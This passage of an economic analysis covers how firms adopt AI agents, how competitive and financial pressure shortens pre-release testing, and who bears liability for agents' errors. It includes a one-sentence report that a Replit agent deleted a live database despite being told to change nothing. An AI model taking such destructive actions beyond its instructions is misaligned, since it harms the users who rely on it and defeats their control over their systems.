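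| Forrester | Large companies | Adopting agents | About 75% |

The share of companies adopting AI agents is higher under looser definitions of an agent. According to Forrester, only a small minority of these companies run agents in meaningful production, not counting chatbots that resemble agents.

### Fear of rivals as a reason

DSIT asked businesses that used or were considering AI for their main reasons. The most common was efficiency or productivity, mentioned by 65%. Only 12% mentioned gaining an advantage over competitors or keeping up with them, and 12% mentioned keeping up with industry trends.

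Longer interviews with 100 of the businesses gave a different impression. Many of those using AI said their main reason was to stay competitive, and they feared falling behind without it. They also tended to believe that most businesses already used AI, when five in six did not. A manager who judges the firm against its peers, as Cyert and March described, would then wrongly conclude that it was behind. The mistake is easy to make because companies announce their AI projects, which makes firms without any less visible.

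Interviewees in *Making Sense of AI Limitations* (2025) said that after competitors show off a project in public, people inside and outside the firm ask what it is doing about AI and want to see a plan. One interviewee contrasted this pressure with companies looking for good uses for AI themselves.

These interviews are good evidence that managers feel pressure from rivals, but firms can feel that pressure without being behind. EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), a poll of 500 leaders at large American technology companies, found that 97% considered autonomous AI a high or essential priority for their long-term competitive strategy. A share that high must include firms that are ahead of their competitors as well as firms that are behind.

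### Stronger firms adopt first

Companies that are doing well tend to use more AI. Bonney and colleagues found that businesses that performed better commercially used it in more functions and for more tasks, and invested more in it. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that among large listed technology companies, the more advanced adopters tended to have a high Tobin's q, which is a company's market value relative to the cost of replacing its assets. The Office for National Statistics found that 49% of British businesses with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 28% of those with fewer than ten, and that better-managed firms were more likely to adopt it.

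The better performance more likely reflects already strong firms adopting AI first than AI improving their results. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that over 80% of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. In McKinsey's survey, only 37% of respondents credited AI with any effect on operating profit. Both findings are based on executives' impressions, not measurements.

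Comparing strong firms with weak ones does not show what a firm does after its results get worse. Most research on AI and financial trouble is on the reverse question, whether adopting AI changes a firm's performance and risk. *Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments* (2025) reviews such studies and finds mixed evidence on efficiency. It also raises the possibility that adoption encourages firms to take more strategic risks. If so, a firm could adopt AI early and take more risks without ever having been behind.

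The Census Bureau's survey could help researchers see whether firms whose results have just worsened are quicker to adopt AI. It asks the same businesses about their performance and AI use every 12 weeks for a year. However, only about 10% of businesses respond.

Even a clear answer would cover only half of the problem. Trailing firms might adopt agents later than leaders and still test them less.

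### How much testing comes before release

In EY's poll, 85% of technology leaders said their organisation prioritised speed to market and managed the risks as the technology developed, while 15% prioritised exhaustive checks before launch. The question offered only these two extremes, so a company that tests for a month and then launches probably falls into the 85%. But even if half of the companies were ahead of their rivals and that half included all of the careful 15%, 70% of the leading companies would still have chosen speed.

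Half of the respondents said the people in charge of AI governance could halt an important project on their own authority, while 42% said this required the board or chief executive. Respondents estimated that 52% of AI projects started by individual departments had no formal approval.

A study by the testing company QualiZeal and HFS Research found that 15% of firms had a testing method designed for AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *57% of Enterprises Deploy GenAI, but Just 15% Have Purpose-Built AI Testing* (2026). Among firms already running AI in production, 37% had no named function accountable for its quality. The study covered only 101 American leaders, and QualiZeal stands to gain from a finding that firms test too little.

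In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed the builders of 86 agents in live or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. About 74% relied mainly on people to judge the agent's work. Fifteen of the 20 teams used no formal benchmark and instead compared versions on live users or asked experts. Builders compensated by limiting what agents could do, and 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Several teams released an agent to their own staff first, where a mistake would do less harm.

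The sample came partly from the researchers' professional networks and included only agents that had reached the pilot stage, so typical practice is probably worse.

A company adopting an agent also can't rely on the developer's tests of the model alone. *AlphaEval* (2026) describes trials of agents on 94 tasks taken from seven companies, in which one model's score could vary by 11 to 15 points out of 100 depending on the agent software built around it.

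Firms can also release an agent too early through an honest mistake. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats an AI system's knowledge as a line with gaps in it, where wider gaps mean worse errors. A benchmark gives every gap about the same weight, but real tasks fall into wide gaps more often because those cover more of the line. Suppose one gap is 1 unit wide and another is 9. Their average width is 5, but nine in ten of the tasks that fall into a gap fall into the wide one, so the average gap width across those tasks is 8.2.

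In general, the benchmark understates the typical gap by a factor of 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. In this example the factor is 1.64. A firm that adopts as soon as the measured benefit reaches the break-even level would therefore adopt too early, because the measured benefit would need to be at least 1.64 times that level. A firm can make this mistake without any rivals, so hasty adoption is weak evidence of competitive pressure.

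Some companies seem to be getting more careful. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, reports two VentureBeat surveys of organisations that use agents. In July 2026, 75% already let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year. In August the figure was 56%. Opinion rarely changes that fast, so part of the drop may come from different people answering. In a Deloitte survey, 70% of leaders said that being unable to trust and govern agents was an obstacle.

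### What companies have said about their failures

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, gives the clearest account of adopting AI under pressure. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service staff. Investors had cut its valuation from $45.6 billion to $6.7 billion in 2022, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna then began hiring people for customer service again. This is consistent with skimping on quality under pressure, but Siemiatkowski blamed the focus on cost and did not say that Klarna was trying to catch up with a rival.

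Commonwealth Bank, the largest bank in Australia, was not behind its domestic competitors when it said in July 2025 that it would cut 45 jobs because a voice bot had reduced the number of calls. Its staff union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime to handle them. The following month the bank reversed the cuts and admitted that its initial assessment had been inadequate, but it did not explain why it had hurried.

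Motive is even harder to judge in other failures. In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company separated test databases from live ones. Lemkin was trying out the tool, and nothing suggests that a competitor had rushed him. *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) describes how Adobe, Salesforce and two other companies learned to use fewer agents for more specific purposes, a change that could be the ordinary result of trying something new.

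### How long should a company test?

A simple calculation shows how pressure could shorten testing even at a company that weighs the costs sensibly. Suppose that releasing an agent untested would cause expected harm H, and that each week of testing removes a constant proportion of the remaining risk, at rate k. Waiting costs the company c a week in lost savings or sales, and the company pays a share s of any harm. If it tests for t weeks, its total expected cost is

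ct + sHe^(−kt)

The first part rises with every week of testing and the second part falls. The company should stop when another week would cost as much as it saves, which happens at

t = ln(ksH ÷ c) ÷ k

If ksH is smaller than c, even the first week isn't worth it and the company releases the agent at once.

Suppose H is $50 million and k is 0.1, so a week of testing removes about a tenth of the risk. A secure company loses $0.5 million per week of delay and would pay 80% of the harm. A company under pressure loses $1 million per week because customers are leaving, and would pay only 50% of the harm because it would go bankrupt before paying the rest. The table also includes two other companies.

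| Company | Cost of delay per week | Share of harm it pays | k | Weeks of testing | Expected harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | $0.5m | 80% | 0.1 | 20.8 | $6.3m |
| Pressed | $1m | 50% | 0.1 | 9.2 | $20m |
| Leader defending its position | $2m | 80% | 0.1 | 6.9 | $25m |
| Secure, with better tests | $0.5m | 80% | 0.4 | 8.7 | $1.6m |

The pressed company tests for about 7 fewer weeks because delay costs it more, and nearly 5 fewer because it bears a smaller share of the harm.

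If two companies have the same H and k, the one with the larger s ÷ c tests longer. The secure company would therefore test for less time than the pressed one if delay cost it more than $1.6 million a week, which is plausible for a market leader whose customers expect it to offer the new service first. The pressed company could also test longer, but only if an accident would cost it more than the harm itself, for example because its remaining customers would leave.

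The last row shows why weeks of testing are a poor measure of care. A company whose tests find faults four times as fast finishes sooner than the pressed company and leaves less than a tenth as much harm. A trailing company that cannot afford good tests could therefore test for longer and still release the more dangerous agent.

If a company tests an agent at all, it stops when the remaining expected harm falls to c ÷ (ks). This level does not depend on H, so a more dangerous agent gets more testing but is left with the same expected harm. For the pressed company the level is $20 million, so it would not test an agent with an expected harm of $15 million, while the secure company would test it for almost 9 weeks.

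A company can let an agent draft replies for staff to approve while it continues testing, although the calculation assumes it must either test or release. This earns some of the savings early, which lowers the cost of delay and gives even a company under competitive pressure a reason to wait.

### Who pays for an agent's mistakes

The pressed company would test for 16 weeks instead of 9 if it had to pay for all of the harm, so liability rules affect safety. *UK businesses are more excited about AI than ever before* (Moore, 2026) reports IBM research in which British businesses disagreed about who is responsible for AI. One architecture practice told DSIT that it did not know who would be liable if an AI tool made a mistake in a building's design.

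A company that adopts an AI system is usually responsible to its customers for what the system does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had given a passenger wrong advice about refunds for bereavement fares. Air Canada argued before a British Columbia tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded about C$650 in damages. Few people will sue over a loss that small, so a company whose system makes many small errors may pay for only a fraction of them.

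The adopter may then try to recover its losses from the supplier. Standard software contracts often cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees. If a company pays $200,000 a year for an agent that causes a loss of $5 million, such a cap would leave the company with at least 96% of the loss. The cap gives adopters a strong reason to test the agent, unless they limit their own liability to customers in the same way, but it gives the supplier, which knows the system better, much less reason to test it.

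Insurance can further weaken the adopter's incentive to test an agent, but some insurers are withdrawing cover for AI. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Specialist insurers have begun to sell separate cover for AI errors. An insurer that inspects the agent and charges careless companies more could restore the incentive to test, much as lenders restrain firms through covenants.

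The EU's revised product liability directive applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, including software. The maker of a defective product must compensate people for death, injury, damaged property or destroyed personal data, even if it was not careless. A company that substantially modifies an agent can count as its maker. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as a wrongly refused refund, which are the most likely harm from many office agents. The EU's AI Act requires companies that use high-risk AI, for example in hiring, to assign trained people to oversee it. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

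The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so courts apply ordinary rules on negligence, contracts and discrimination. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously. In a case about Workday's hiring software, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that a supplier could also be liable for discrimination as the agent of the employers who use its product.

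None of this helps the victims of a company with no money or insurance.

### How agents differ from drugs, cars and loans

Most companies don't have to pass an independent test before they release an agent, whereas drug trials stop most bad drugs before sale. An agent can also change after testing, because a supplier may replace the model inside it several times a year, while a drug's formula stays the same. In *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026), technology managers said companies should test agents again when this happens. Some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed had found that a newer model could break a working agent, and at least one kept the old model running alongside the new one.

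Repeated testing widens the gap between secure and pressed companies. If a new model restores half of the original $50 million of expected harm, the secure company in the earlier example would test again for 14 weeks and the pressed company for only 2.

Mistakes can also spread across companies. Seventeen of the 20 teams used commercial rather than open-source models, and few companies make the best commercial models. A faulty update to a popular model could cause errors at hundreds of adopters in the same week, including careful ones.

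Agents are easier to control in other ways. A company can switch one off in minutes, restore a deleted record from a backup, or cap the refunds an agent can issue without human approval at $50, whereas a bank cannot take back a bad loan. Agents can also keep a record of every action, so a company could measure its error rate far more precisely than an airline can measure its chance of a crash. But outsiders rarely see those records, agents have no equivalent of the recall database, and a company that stops using a faulty agent may never tell anyone why.

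### What each explanation predicts

The explanations that researchers have tested in other industries give different predictions for adopters.

| Explanation | Prediction | Condition | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skimping on review staff | Companies short of cash cut the people who check agents, and errors rise some months later | Borrowing is expensive, and customers cannot see the cuts | After an outside loss of cash, companies check as much of their agents' work as before |
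| Haste after a setback | Companies that miss a public target buy an agent within a year, test it briefly and abandon it more often | The agent promises savings before the next results | Agents bought after a setback last as long as others |
| Copying rivals | Launches follow competitors' announcements, whether or not the company is behind | Companies see launches more clearly than failures | Launches are no more common after a rival's announcement |
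| Caution near failure | Companies close to bankruptcy give agents less authority | One bad error could end the company, and waiting would not | Distressed companies give agents more authority than similar healthy ones |
| Lack of funds | Weak companies adopt later and choose cheaper agents | Useful agents are expensive to install and run | Companies that receive a windfall adopt no faster than before |

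A lack of money best fits the evidence on which companies adopt agents first. In McKinsey's survey, the share of large organisations scaling agents rose from 27% to 40%, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%. About a fifth of respondents said running costs had limited their use of AI. But large companies also have more repetitive work to hand over, so they might adopt first even if money made no difference. Basic tools are also cheap, since 27% of the British businesses using AI told DSIT they had spent nothing on it in 2024. A lack of money is therefore more likely to stop a weak company from adopting an agent connected to its accounts and customer records than from adopting a chatbot.

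Skimping is the most worrying of these predictions because so many adopters depend on people to check their agents' work. Suppose ten employees each check 200 of an agent's decisions a day and catch 90% of its errors. If the agent gets 2% of the 2,000 decisions wrong, it makes 40 errors and 4 get through. If the company cuts the team to five and each still checks 200, nobody checks the other 1,000 decisions, and 22 errors get through each day (20 unchecked and 2 missed by reviewers), even though the agent's error rate hasn't changed. A company could make this cut without changing its policy of human oversight, and spending on review is as easy to postpone as the maintenance and training that indebted firms cut.

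The interviews support the idea that firms copy their rivals, and players in the AI race experiment also tended to act recklessly when their opponent did. Copying would make leaders and followers look alike.

Caution and lack of funds would each lead failing companies to adopt few AI agents. If many of these companies adopted agents once the price fell, that would mean money had been the obstacle, but if they still did not, fear of a fatal mistake would be the better explanation.

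One company could experience several of these effects. A firm that loses ground might adopt agents two years after the leader because it lacks money, then cut the pilot short because it started late, and later reduce the staff who check the agents' work. It would have fewer agents than the leader and look cautious in surveys that count adopters, but each agent would be more likely to cause harm, as with the distressed oil companies that drilled fewer wells but polluted more often at each.
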